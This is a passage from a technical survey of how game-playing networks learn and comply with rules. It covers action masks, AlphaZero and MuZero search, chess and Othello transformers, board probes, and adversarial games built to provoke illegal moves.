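Masks also helped in more recent experiments, but by much less. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, trained agents on Craftax, a survival and dungeon game with 43 actions. With the most elaborate of three network designs, the average reward was 45.6 with a mask and 43.9 without. With the simplest, it was 30.4 with a mask and 26.9 without. In an easier version of the game, the most elaborate design did slightly better without a mask, averaging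 19.2 against 18.9. Much of the difference from the 2020 results is probably because an agent finds valid actions far more often when choosing among 43 actions than among billions of commands.

Zabounidis and colleagues also explain why training without a mask is slow. Descending a staircase is invalid almost everywhere in a dungeon. Each failed attempt lowers the score of "descend", and because positions share weights, the score also falls at staircases the agent has not yet reached. If the network starts with equal probabilities for n actions, then after T training steps the probability of the action at such an unvisited position is at most

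exp(−K) / n,

where K is the sum of all the downward pushes that have carried over to that position. The proof assumes that the invalid action is always worse than some valid one, and that the network represents the visited and unvisited positions in overlapping ways. It also treats that representation as fixed, although in a deep network it changes during training.

In Craftax, the probability of descending when on a staircase fell from 1/43, or about 0.023, to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames, then stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million frames. En passant in chess, like descending in Craftax, is illegal in most positions, so an unmasked agent might be slow to discover it, although these experiments did not include chess.

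*Confessions of a Masked MDP* (Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy, 2026) argues that penalties also waste information. An action's validity in a given state is fixed, so one attempt can settle it, whereas rewards may be noisy and need averaging. A penalty mixes the two into a single number. In the paper's model, an action is valid if a sum of d known features, multiplied by unknown weights, is positive, and every attempt reveals the exact sum. An agent that never tries an action it could have worked out to be invalid then makes at most d invalid attempts, because each one reduces the number of unknowns by one. Real games give less information, since a referee says only that a move is illegal, not how far it was from being legal.

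### Removing the mask after training

If a masked agent has learned the rules, it should still play legally when the mask is removed. Huang and Ontañón found that without the mask, their agents kept part of their skill (see the last column of the table) and did much better than the penalised agents on the larger maps. But the agents trained with masks chose an invalid unit about 64 times per game on the smallest map and 165 times on the 16 × 16 map. A game lasts at most 200 steps, so on the 16 × 16 map they made this error in more than four out of five steps.

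Zabounidis and colleagues found that without the mask, their Craftax agents' average rewards fell from 30.4–45.6 to −0.9, whichever network design they used. In a simple corridor task from the game MiniHack, where the agent must open doors, scores fell from 0.9–1.0 to 0.1–0.3. The tasks may explain part of the contrast with the 2020 result, because a harvester with no active opponent can waste most of its steps and still collect something.

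They traced the failure to the network's internal activity. In masked agents, this activity was similar whether an action was valid or invalid, with a correlation of about 0.8 or higher, because the mask had made it unnecessary for the network to distinguish the two cases.

To remedy this, they also trained the network to predict which actions are valid, using the true mask as the correct labels. Training gave the most weight to errors that would most change the agent's behaviour. The best Craftax agent using these predictions scored 43.2, compared with 48.8 using the true mask. This agent had learned much of what the mask encodes, but only because its training included correct labels for every action.

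### What AlphaZero takes from the rules and MuZero learns

DeepMind's AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength in chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi through self-play, uses the rules for more than filtering its final choice. Before each move it runs hundreds of simulations, which together build a tree of possible continuations. At every position in the tree, the simulation follows the move with the highest value of

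Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Here Q is the average value found so far for the move, P is the prior, or the network's initial probability for the move, N(s, a) is the number of earlier visits to the move, and N(s) is the total for all moves in that position. The factor c grows slowly with the number of visits. The search visits moves with a high prior early and visits moves that turn out well more often. AlphaZero then chooses the move it plays according to the visit counts.

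DeepMind's MuZero runs much the same search as AlphaZero, but without a simulator. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) lists three places where AlphaZero relies on the rules and describes what MuZero does instead.

| Use of the rules in the search | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Transitions | The simulator computes the next position | A network computes the next hidden state |
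| Available actions | Legal moves mask the prior at every position in the tree | Legal moves mask the prior only at the root, the actual current position |
| Endings | The search stops at a finished game and uses the true result | The search may continue past the end, using values from the network |

In MuZero, a hidden state is a list of numbers that stands in for a position. One network turns the real board into the first hidden state, a second turns a hidden state and a move into the next one, and a third estimates the best moves and the likely result. Training takes a stretch of a recorded game, runs the networks five moves ahead, and compares their predictions with the search's visit counts, the rewards and the final result. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) points out that this training never requires the model to predict future boards or hidden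 states. The model therefore does not have to represent the rules in any recognisable form.

Schrittwieser and colleagues describe MuZero as having no knowledge of the game rules, which is true only of its search below the root. During play, the environment still updates the board after each move and provides the legal moves and the result.

MuZero can work without a mask inside the tree because training lowers the probability its prior gives to illegal moves. The mask at the root prevents visits to illegal moves, so their training target is always zero. In the four-move example, the target might be 0 for a, 0.75 for b, 0 for c and 0.25 for d. Training on this target lowers the 0.40 probability that the network gives move a, which the masked policy gradient did not do.

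The same applies to imagined positions. The target for the hidden state three moves ahead comes from the search MuZero ran when the game actually reached that point, and that search also masked illegal moves at its root. The prior for illegal moves therefore falls towards zero there too. This shrinks the second term of the search formula, so the search is unlikely to try those moves. Schrittwieser and colleagues say that the network quickly learns not to predict actions that never occur in its training games.

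Training treats a finished game as a state that no further move can change, so the network should keep predicting the same result if the search continues past the end of the game.

Replacing the simulator with a learned model did not reduce playing strength. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go with a smaller network. It also played Go as well as a search that used a perfect simulator when both had about 100 times as long per move as in training.

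### Illegal positions inside MuZero's search

The argument for leaving out the mask covers only positions like those in the training games, and a search can reach positions unlike them. Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting the Learned Model in MuZero Planning*, examined what the search contains. They trained small MuZero agents on 9 × 9 Go, Gomoku (five-in-a-row) and three Atari video games. They added a decoder to each agent, a network that turns a hidden state back into a picture of the board or screen. The decoder did not weaken the agents in the two board games.

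In a sample MuZero search tree from Gomoku, legal positions decoded into accurate boards and impossible ones into blurred boards. One impossible position had a stone placed on an occupied point, and several others came after the end of the game. In one branch, White completed five in a row after Black had already won. Guei and colleagues conclude that MuZero is unfamiliar with such positions, but the decoder had not trained on them either and may account for some of the blur.

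They then counted the positions beyond the end of the game in Gomoku searches of different sizes. These positions made up a larger share of the search in the last few moves before the end, and in larger searches, such as those with 1,600 simulations. As fewer legal continuations remain, more of the search has to go into impossible ones. The count did not include stones placed on occupied points, so their frequency is unknown.

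The impossible positions did surprisingly little harm. When White made five in a row after the game had ended, the estimated value did not change, as the training on finished games would suggest. Across 500 games, the estimated values stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game and became unreliable after that.

Averaging also helps, because the search judges a move by the mean value of many positions below it. In Go and Gomoku, the error in the mean over 15 or 30 successive positions was much smaller than the error for a single position, probably because overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled. Averaging would not help if the errors were all in the same direction.

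Guei and colleagues also varied the number of simulations per move. In Go and Gomoku, more search made the agents stronger, even though the search reached more impossible positions. In the Atari games Breakout and Ms. Pacman, where the model was less accurate, performance fell once the search reached thousands of simulations. Because this experiment changed only the amount of search, it does not isolate the effect of the illegal branches. A direct test would compare the same agent with and without a mask at every position in the tree.

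### Where the learned model breaks down

MuZero's model is most reliable for the kind of play that produced its training data. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 80 agents on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing Breakout. They compared the rewards each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the sequence earned. The errors were larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. In the first two tasks, models from early in training were also poor at judging the better policies that the same agents learned later.

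They then replaced the prior with equal probabilities for all actions, so that the search could explore freely. This worked with the true simulator, but with the learned model the search did much worse in the pole task and failed completely in the other two. The prior therefore both saves time and keeps the search among actions for which the model is accurate. The result suggests that a search without the prior would also run into more illegal moves in board games, since in MuZero only the prior steers the search away from them below the root. However, none of the tasks tested is a board game, and Guei and colleagues found that MuZero learns board games more accurately than Atari games.

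Some forms of search don't use a prior at all. For these, Oliveira and Oliveira (2022), in *Assessing Policy, Loss and Planning Combinations in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to predict the mask directly for each hidden state. The predicted mask M(s, a) is close to 1 if the move seems legal and close to 0 if it does not. When comparing moves, the search replaces the ordinary value Q with

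M · Q + (1 − M) · c,

where c is a penalty, set to −1 for tic-tac-toe. A legal-looking move with M = 0.9 and Q = 0.2 scores 0.08. A move with M = 0.1 scores −0.82, even if the network gives it a Q of 0.8. In theory the penalty should be infinite, but the predicted masks contain errors, and an infinite penalty would rule out any legal move with M even slightly below 1.

Oliveira and Oliveira's best tic-tac-toe agents averaged 0.48 points per game against a scripted opponent that blocked threats but otherwise moved at random. A win scored 1 and a loss −1, and they expected a very good player to average about 0.5. The result is only indirect evidence that the predicted masks were accurate, since a search can still find good moves when the masks contain some errors.

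### What the strength of these agents shows about compliance

AlphaZero and MuZero play legally because the environment removes illegal moves before they choose. Under a mask, the network in the four-move example would also play only legal moves, even though it puts 0.60 of its probability on illegal ones. Retraining AlphaZero on chess variants doesn't test compliance, because the new rules go into the simulator. Having a language model choose only from a list of legal moves doesn't test it either.

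*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes a chess network that estimates the value of each legal move. A separate move generator lists those moves, which the paper calls standard practice in chess AI. Without the list, the network is very poor at picking out legal moves because training never adjusted its outputs for illegal ones, and this weakness can't be inferred from how well it plays.

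To find out what an agent trained with a mask has learned about the rules, an experimenter must measure how much probability it gives to legal moves before the mask is applied, or let it play without the mask. This knowledge matters most when there is no quick way to filter out illegal moves. Reboul and colleagues give the example of building design, where checking whether a single change meets the project's constraints may take extensive simulation.

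## Networks trained on chess records

AlphaZero and MuZero could rely on ordinary code to remove illegal moves. A sequence network has no such code and has to learn the rules from games played by people or programs.

### Learning from move lists

In UCI notation, a game might begin e2e4 e7e5 g1f3. Toshniwal and colleagues split such lines into single squares, so the input to their network was e2, e4, e7, e5, g1, f3. Nothing in this input shows that g1 holds a knight, or even that the players take turns. Training reduces the loss −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually followed. For example, the loss is 0.69 if the network gave f3 a probability of 0.5, and 4.61 if it gave f3 a probability of 0.01.

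Chess records contain no illegal moves, so any probability a network assigns to one raises its loss, and training gradually shifts that probability to other moves. Training also lowers the probability of legal moves that nobody plays, for the same reason.

Toshniwal and colleagues trained a transformer with 85 million parameters on games from Millionbase, a collection of high-quality games. In their main 2021 test, the network was given the square of a piece other than a pawn and had to predict the piece's destination. One version of the test used the piece that the player moved next, and the other used a randomly chosen piece that also had a legal move. The table gives the share of 1,000 prompts for which the network's first choice was legal.

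| Training games | Piece the player moved | Another movable piece |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 74.0% | 65.5% |
| 50,000 | 92.9% | 85.8% |
| 200,000 | 97.7% | 91.9% |

The other pieces were harder partly because some had only pointless moves, which are rare in real games. The test is easier than choosing a whole move, since the prompt names a piece that can move.

Extra information about the pieces helped when games were scarce. With 15,000 games, adding a letter for the type of piece to a quarter of the training moves raised the share of legal moves from 74.0% to 88.4%. Moves that the type of piece cannot make fell from 168 to 20, but moves through a blocking piece rose from 48 to 58. The added letters evidently did not help the network learn when a piece's path is blocked.

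The errors of the network trained on 200,000 games clustered around check. The network left its own king under attack in 12 of 989 prompts. None of these 12 errors came from the 835 prompts in which the king was not in check and another piece had to move. Seven came from the 26 prompts in which the king was in check and another piece had to end the check. When the prompt named a random piece instead of the one the player moved, the network failed in 16 of the 33 cases in which another piece had to end the check.

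### A board inside the network

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, used 80 times as many games, 16 million from the online chess site Lichess. The networks processed them in SAN, one character at a time. A network with 25 million parameters made legal moves 99.6% of the time, and one with 50 million, 99.8%. In a separate test with five sampled moves in each of 5,000 positions, the rates were 99.8% and 99.9%. Memorised games cannot explain this, because all 100 games in a sample had departed from the training data by the tenth turn.

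Karvonen then looked for the board inside the network using linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read the network's internal activity, to predict what stands on each square. The best probe was right for 99.6% of squares, compared with 74.7% for a probe on an untrained network of the same design. A probe shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it, so Karvonen also edited the internal board. Karvonen subtracted a piece that the larger network was about to move, leaving the list of moves unchanged. This raised the share of the network's moves that were legal on a board without that piece from 40.5% to 92.0%, which shows that the network was using its internal board to choose moves.

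The edit blurred neighbouring pieces, which may have caused some of the 8% of moves that were still illegal, rather than a gap in what the network had learned about the rules.

### Games built to provoke an illegal move

A network with an error rate this low may still play illegally in some positions. Balogh and Jelasity tested this by searching for legal games after which a network would make an illegal move. They trained 24 networks, each with 86 million parameters, using six sets of games and four training methods.

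The attacker plays White, and the network plays Black, always choosing the move it rates most probable. At each turn, the attacker adds each legal move in turn to the game so far and reads the probabilities that the network gives to possible replies. It then plays the move for which the most probable illegal reply has the highest probability. If that probability is 0.05 after one move and 0.30 after another, the attacker plays the second. A later version of the attack uses the total probability of all illegal replies instead. Because White plays only legal moves, a sound network would always reply with a legal move.

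Each network played 1,000 games, starting from different openings in its own training set. The table covers networks given ordinary next-move training. The last two columns give the share of games in which the network broke the rules, either by making an illegal move or by wrongly declaring the game over. The attack shown is the later version.

| Training games | Legal moves in unseen games | Violation against random moves | Violation under attack |
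|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.34% | 95.4% | 100.0% |
| 2 million random | 99.14% | 85.4% | 99.9% |
| 10 million random | 99.86% | 67.3% | 99.4% |
| 500,000 from Millionbase | 96.40% | 82.3% | 100.0% |
| 8 million by the chess engine Stockfish | 99.77% | 14.9% | 64.4% |
| 16 million from Lichess | 99.85% | 10.7% | 48.1% |

Across all four training methods, networks trained on 500,000 games made legal moves 94.65 to 96.71% of the time in unseen games, and those trained on the three largest sets did so 99.75 to 99.98% of the time. None of the 24 networks was sound. The Lichess network's moves were illegal 0.15% of the time. If errors were independent, it would break the rules in about 6% of games in which it made 40 moves, but under adversarial attack it broke them in nearly half its games.

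The first version of the attack also worked with another way of choosing moves and another network design. It succeeded in 65.4% of games when the Lichess network sampled from its four most probable tokens. It succeeded in 65.9% of games against a network with a different transformer design, LLaMA, which was trained on the same games and played its most probable moves rather than sampling.

Every network's most common errors included trying to move a piece that had no legal move, for example because it was blocked or could not answer a check. Networks trained on random games had the most trouble with king moves, while those trained on the Stockfish and Lichess sets had the most trouble with pawns.

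Balogh and Jelasity also trained probes to read the board, and their results seem to contradict Karvonen's. One attack chose the moves that most misled the probe, but it was among the weakest. Only 19% of the illegal moves it drew from the Lichess network would have been legal on the board the probe reported. Training the network to report the board as well as predict moves made the probe almost perfect but barely changed the success of the attacks. They conclude that the board the probe reads has little influence on the network's moves.

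Balogh and Jelasity's probes read the last layer, while Karvonen's edits worked best in the middle layers. When Karvonen edited one layer at a time in the eight-layer network, 85.5% of moves were legal on the altered board after an edit to the fifth layer, but only 42.5% were after an edit to the last layer, hardly more than the 41.0% with no edit. The network probably uses its board in the middle layers to work out a move, so changing the board at the last layer is too late to have much effect. An accurate board at the last layer is therefore weak evidence that the next move will be legal.

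### What human and random games teach

In the table, the networks trained on 10 million random games and on 16 million Lichess games have almost the same share of legal moves in ordinary play, but the Lichess network resists attack far better. This suggests that human games are better training data, though the comparison overstates the Lichess network's advantage in several ways.

Its test games and openings were of the kind it had trained on. When Balogh and Jelasity started the games with random legal moves instead, the success rate of the first version of the attack rose from between 38 and 39% with familiar openings to 66.7% after 20 random moves, 78.5% after 40 and 86.4% after 60. They suggest that a network trained on good play favours a small number of sensible moves, which lead to familiar positions. A network can then look sound because it seldom reaches the positions in which it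 would fail.

The Lichess network's games were also shorter. Against random moves, they lasted 50 moves after the opening on average, counting both sides, compared with 107 for the network trained on 10 million random games. The Lichess network probably won sooner, which gave it fewer chances to make mistakes. No training game ran past 150 moves, and many of the networks became extremely unreliable beyond that point, although the rules of chess do not change there.

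Networks trained on random games do better in some ways. They spread their probability over more of the legal moves, because every legal move is equally likely in the training data. They are also better at recognising when a game has ended. The network trained on 10 million random games recognised the end, without an earlier false alarm, in 68% of games that finished in checkmate or stalemate, compared with 31% for the Lichess network and 4% for the Millionbase network. Most Millionbase games end by resignation or agreement, but this cannot fully explain the difference, because the network trained on Stockfish games, which all end according to the rules, reached only 25%.

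Walker and Lyons (2026) tested state tracking more directly in *Chess-World-Model*. They trained networks on 10 million Lichess games to output the complete position after every move. Because these networks never choose a move, their errors concern the position and not which moves are legal in it. An answer counted as correct only if all 64 squares, the side to move, the castling and en passant rights and the move counters were right. The largest networks, with 35 to 43 million parameters, got 99.95 to 99.99% of positions right in human games and 96.60 to 99.03% in random games cut to the same lengths. Networks therefore have trouble with unfamiliar games at least partly because they lose track of the pieces.

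Another option is to give the network more information about legality during training. Balogh and Jelasity trained a network on all the legal moves in each position, weighted equally, instead of the move actually played. On the Lichess games, this cut the illegal-move rate in ordinary play from 0.15% to 0.02%. Under attack, however, the share of games with a violation rose from 48.1% to 95.1%. The network no longer learned which legal moves were good, so its games ran much longer, and many of its failures came near or beyond the 150-move limit. *Mixture of Masters* rewarded its networks for legal moves but chose not to reward strong play as well, because that would have erased the styles of the individual grandmasters the networks imitated.

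### Withholding the rule about check

Human and random games differ in far more than the rules they illustrate, so these comparisons change many things at once. Marosi and Antal, in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, instead removed the evidence for a single rule. They trained networks on Lichess games from 2024, with each move as one token, and used two methods to withhold examples of how players answer check.

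In the first design, the network receives complete games as input but is not trained to predict the next move when the side to move is in check, which is the case in about 7% of positions. Replies to check still appear in the input as part of the game so far when the network predicts later moves.

In the second design, the network trains only on the 9.1% of games in which nobody gives check, so its training data contains no checks or replies to check.

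Marosi and Antal compared these networks with fully trained ones that predicted moves outside check about equally well, so any difference in how they answered check could not be due to one network being better at chess. They also removed an equal share of randomly chosen training targets, which did not delay learning of the rule. Because they controlled the training data, their experiment can show that the missing examples caused the errors, which a comparison of finished models cannot.

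In the first design, a network with 64 million parameters put 0.48 of its probability on moves that would have been legal if the king had not been in check. The fully trained network put 0.02 on such moves. Both figures are averages over 8,313 positions from games outside the training set. In the first design, the share stayed between 0.46 and 0.50 during the later part of training, while the network's predictions elsewhere kept improving.

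A player that sampled from the first network's probabilities would have ignored the check about half the time. But the network ranked the legal replies almost as well as the fully trained network did, and the legal reply it ranked highest matched the move played about twice as often as a random choice would have. With an action mask, the two networks would have looked nearly equal.

The second design makes this result more surprising, because those networks had never encountered a check. To find out whether they responded to the position or merely favoured common moves, Marosi and Antal built pairs of boards. In each pair, the same piece stands on the same square and has the same two quiet moves, A and B. On the first board, A gets the king out of check and B does not, while on the second the reverse is true. A network passes only if it prefers A on the first board and B on the second. A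 network that ignores the rest of the board prefers the same move both times and scores zero.

The table compares the smallest and largest networks in this test at the first check of a game. There were 18,701 pairs of boards.

| Training | Parameters | Legal probability mass | Favourite legal reply was the move played | Passed on both boards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction of replies to check | 9.7 million | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
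| No prediction of replies to check | 163 million | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Only games without check | 9.7 million | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Only games without check | 163 million | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| All games | 9.7 million | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| All games | 163 million | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.97 |

The pass rate for networks trained on games without check rose with size from 0.65 to 0.78, compared with 0.93 to 0.97 for networks with full training. In 95% of pairs, the largest network trained on games without check favoured move A more strongly on the board where A was legal, and it usually did so even in the pairs it failed.

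A likely source of this ability is the rest of the king-safety rule, which applies even in games without check. Players may not move the king onto an attacked square or move a pinned piece out of the line of attack. To test this, Marosi and Antal trained small networks on few or no check examples and also removed the training targets from positions where one of these restrictions applied. This cut the estimated contribution of the data without check to answering check by 63%. Removing random groups of positions cut it by 33% or 19%, depending on the size of the group.

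The network thus seems to learn the rule about check in parts. It learns from other positions which squares are attacked and which moves would expose the king, but it needs examples of check to learn that a player in check must get out of it before doing anything else. A test limited to choosing the best legal reply would not reveal that this second part is missing, while a test that counts only illegal moves would not show how much of the first part the network has learned.

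The experiment does not estimate how often a large general-purpose model would ignore check. Such a model was probably trained on text stating that a king in check must escape, and none of these networks were. The networks trained on games without check also had at most 163 million parameters, and each size was trained only once.

### Adding the examples back

Marosi and Antal also kept a fraction f of the check examples and removed the rest. For a given position, let O(f) be the odds of a legal reply, meaning the probability on legal moves divided by the probability on moves that leave the king attacked. If the network blends what the check examples teach with what the other positions teach, in proportion to their weight in training, then

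O(f) = f · O(1) + (1 − f) · O(0).

This comparison is between networks that predict moves outside check equally well. Suppose the odds in some position are 19 with all the examples, which gives the legal replies 95% of the probability on these two kinds of move, and 1 with none, which gives them 50%. With a tenth of the examples, the odds are 0.1 × 19 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.8, and the legal replies get 74%. A small share of the examples can therefore produce a large part of the improvement, in this case more than half. For 15 networks with 9.7 million parameters, the predicted odds typically differed from the measured odds by about 4%. For most of the skills tested outside chess, which involved Othello, molecular notation, bracket strings and web text, the formula needed additional fitted parameters.

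A network trained without replies to check learned quickly once training included them again. In the network with 64 million parameters, eight training steps removed most of the tendency to ignore check. Those steps covered about a million moves, including roughly 75,000 replies to check. The total probability assigned to legal moves rose from 0.44 to 0.73, and nearly all of the gain went to king moves. The ranking of the legal replies hardly changed, which suggests that the examples mainly taught the network to use information it could already compute.

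Marosi and Antal measured how much training a network needed to learn the rule, which they counted as learned when the legal probability mass reached 0.6. Starting from the best version of each network trained without check examples, this took 0.10 to 0.78% of the training that a new network of the same size needed. Including the 50 preparatory steps that restarted the training procedure without any check examples raises the range to 3.1 to 7.5%.

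A control experiment tested whether earlier training had made the networks faster at learning any rule. Each reply to check was replaced with another move, using one fixed scrambling of all the move labels. For new networks, the scrambled rule was about as hard to learn as the real one. But networks already trained on the rest of chess needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data to learn the scrambled rule as the real one, so at least part of the benefit of the earlier training was specific to the real rule.

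The saving grew as the network improved at the rest of the game. Let d be the amount by which the log odds of a legal reply, for a fully trained network at the same stage, exceed the log odds at the 0.6 target. The cost, as a share of the data a new network needs, was roughly

0.30 × 10^(−1.12d).

At d = 0 the network still needs 30% of the data, but at d = 1 it needs only about 2%. The value of d predicted the amount of data needed much better than the network's own score on the rule did. Two networks that ignored check equally often could need very different amounts of training to stop.

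Marosi and Antal also made some networks lose the rule after learning it normally, either by no longer training them on replies to check or by deliberately training the rule away. Networks that had never learned the rule needed 5 to 20 times as much data to acquire it as these networks needed to recover it, when both started with the same probability mass on legal moves. After one method of deliberate removal, the rule mostly came back within 12 steps of ordinary training, even without any check examples. The illegal moves alone therefore did not show whether a network had never learned the rule or had learned it and then stopped applying it.

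The last experiment tested whether training a network on one kind of reply to check teaches it another. A player can answer a check by moving the king, by capturing the attacker or, if the attacker is a bishop, rook or queen, by blocking its path with another piece. A knight's check can't be blocked, because knights jump. Marosi and Antal trained the smallest network that had learned from games without check on 3,072 replies to knight checks. They then tested it on 326 new knight checks and on 92 positions in which every legal reply was a block. For comparison, they trained a second copy of the network on 3,072 blocks and a third on 3,072 first checks of any kind.

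| Additional training | Legal probability mass, knight checks | Legal probability mass, block required |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Replies to knight checks | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Blocks | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| Replies to first checks of any kind | 0.86 | 0.62 |

A single sentence in the rulebook forbids leaving the king in check, but training the network on thousands of correct replies to knight checks did not make it better at answering checks that had to be blocked. In those positions, its legal probability mass fell slightly, from 0.39 to 0.35, the same drop as after training on 3,072 ordinary moves from earlier in those games. In 860 positions where a block was just one of the legal replies, the training on knight checks raised legal probability mass from 0.44 to 0.58, presumably because the king could also move or a piece could capture the attacker, as in replies to a knight check.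 Each result comes from a single training run, and the test of forced blocks is small, but the differences are large.

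## Networks trained on Othello records

Othello has few rules, but a network that learns the game from records has many flipped discs to keep track of. This makes Othello a good game for studying whether a network that plays legally works out the position and applies the rules to it, or relies on a cruder method. The chess networks raise the same question.

### The original experiment

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move in Othello games. The input listed only the squares played, with one token for each of the 60 squares that start empty. Nothing in it showed that the squares form a grid. One version, OthelloGPT, was trained on 20 million random games, and another on about 112,000 championship games between people.

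Li and colleagues then tested each network on games it had not seen, checking at every point whether the move it rated most probable was legal. They also trained probes to read from the network's activity whether each square was empty, black or white. A linear probe can only take weighted sums of that activity, while their nonlinear probe had an extra layer of its own. The table gives the results for the best layer of each network.

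| Training | Illegal first choices | Squares misread, linear probe | Squares misread, nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.29% | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Championship games | 5.17% | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Random games | 0.01% | 20.4% | 1.7% |

To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues removed every game that opens with C5, a quarter of all possible games, and trained a new network on the rest. Its top-ranked move was still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

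As Karvonen later did with chess, the researchers next edited OthelloGPT's internal representation of the board to see whether its predictions would change. Each edit changed one disc's colour without changing the list of moves. They adjusted, in small steps, the 512 numbers the network computes at the latest move so that the nonlinear probe reported the new colour. If the altered board had N legal moves, they took the network's N most probable moves and counted as errors the illegal moves in that list and the legal moves missing from it.

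The edits reduced the average number of errors in the list of predicted moves from 2.68 to 0.12 across 1,000 positions. Each illegal move in the list displaces a legal one and counts as two errors, so with an average of 0.12, the whole list was right in at least 94% of cases. The edits worked just as well on 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, cutting the average from 2.59 to 0.06, even though the network cannot have memorised replies to those boards.

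Li and colleagues also edited each square in turn to see which ones affected the network's top-ranked move. In the network trained on random games, almost all of these were squares that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as expected of a network that imitates strong players.

### Mine and theirs

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained a linear probe to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. It classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75.0% for a linear probe trained on black and white. This result largely answered a possible objection to the nonlinear probe, that it had itself reconstructed the board from cruder information in the network.

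If you know whose turn it is, you can work out either description of the board from the other. A disc is black if it belongs to the player to move and black is to move, or if it belongs to the opponent and white is to move. No weighted sum can express this kind of either-or condition, so the first linear probe could fail even though the information was there.

Nanda and colleagues also simplified the editing. To change a disc's owner, they added a fixed list of numbers to the network's activity at each layer. This cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and similar edits that erased a disc cut it from 2.73 to 0.02.

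Later work supports the view that OthelloGPT computes the state of the board. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) introduced a probe that combines one pattern for each square with one for each owner, instead of learning a separate pattern for every square-owner pair. In a test by Cao and colleagues, this probe classified 99.2% of squares correctly, compared with 99.4% for an ordinary linear probe with nearly twice as many parameters. The network therefore seems to represent ownership in much the same way on every square.

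Cao and colleagues also checked that the internal board follows the flipping rule. They took 1,000 moves that flip exactly one disc and compared each with another legal move that does not flip it. The probe's odds in favour of the disc's new colour were about a million times higher after the move that flips the disc.

### Many small rules

None of this shows how the network computes the board or gets from the board to the legal moves. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) looked at individual neurons and found many rules that each cover a small part of the board. One rule in effect marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's if someone has just played A4 and B4 and C4 are occupied. The rule does not check who owned the discs on B4 and C4, so it sometimes fires when A4 has captured nothing there, and later layers correct the mistake.

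The researchers found similar neurons for choosing moves, which respond to the lines of discs that make a move legal. A corner square has 18 such patterns, because a line can run in three directions and contain one to six opposing discs. The whole board has 1,036 patterns. In layers 4 to 6, single neurons tied to one move recognised 75.2% of the board's patterns almost perfectly, with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) above 0.99. With a looser threshold of 0.9 and all neurons included, the share was 90.6%.

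When Lin and colleagues switched off such neurons in layers 3 to 6, the probability of the associated move fell by 1.5 percentage points on average, while the probabilities of other squares hardly changed. Switching off those in the last layer raised the associated move's probability by 15 points, so the last layer seems to suppress moves. The researchers suggest that this keeps the probabilities even, since every legal move is equally likely in random games. Other neurons respond mainly to the move number, which helps prediction because corners are rarely legal early on.

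In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search for neurons that follow explicit rules. They fitted a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to each neuron's activity. The better the tree predicts when the neuron fires, the more closely the neuron follows an explicit rule.

Nanda and colleagues had already found signs of shortcuts in the second half of the game. From about move 30, the network often identified all the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the one where the probe first read the whole board correctly. By then most squares are full, and an empty one is likely to be a legal move. The network still used its representation of the board in these later positions, since editing that representation cut the average errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

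The two readings conflict less than their names suggest, because Lin and colleagues mainly dispute that the network computes the board with a short, general procedure. Commenters on their post replied that a transformer may have no better option. Working out the board move by move can take up to 60 sequential steps, but OthelloGPT has only eight layers. It also cannot look up the finished board from an earlier move when it starts computing the current one. Even an ordinary program for checking legal moves looks like a long series of local checks when it runs.

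Rule compliance depends mainly on whether the local rules cover every case. A complete set of correct local rules would give the same legal moves as the rulebook, even if the set were untidy. OthelloGPT's first choice is illegal 0.01% of the time. Lin and colleagues suggest that these errors may come from rare cases its local rules handle badly, but they did not examine the errors.

### Where a readable board can mislead

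Editing a network's internal representation of the board tests the network on boards that recorded games never reach. A probe may show whether the network made an illegal move because it represented the board incorrectly or because it used a correct representation incorrectly. Counting illegal moves can do neither, but both methods depend on the probe reading the information the network uses.

The black-and-white probe shows that a probe can miss a board that the network represents, but a probe can also appear to find one that the network does not represent. In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) trained networks on ordinary Othello and three simpler variants. In one variant, discs never flip, so each square can only ever hold one colour. A probe could then report every colour correctly using only a list of occupied squares.

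Probes recovered the board state accurately in all four games, but edits made through those probes became less effective with each simplification of the rules. They were already much less effective in a variant that keeps flipping but lets players place a disc next to any of their own, although the legal moves there still depend on the whole board. Brodjian and colleagues also warn that a failed edit shows only that the probe did not provide a way to control the network, since another kind of edit might succeed.

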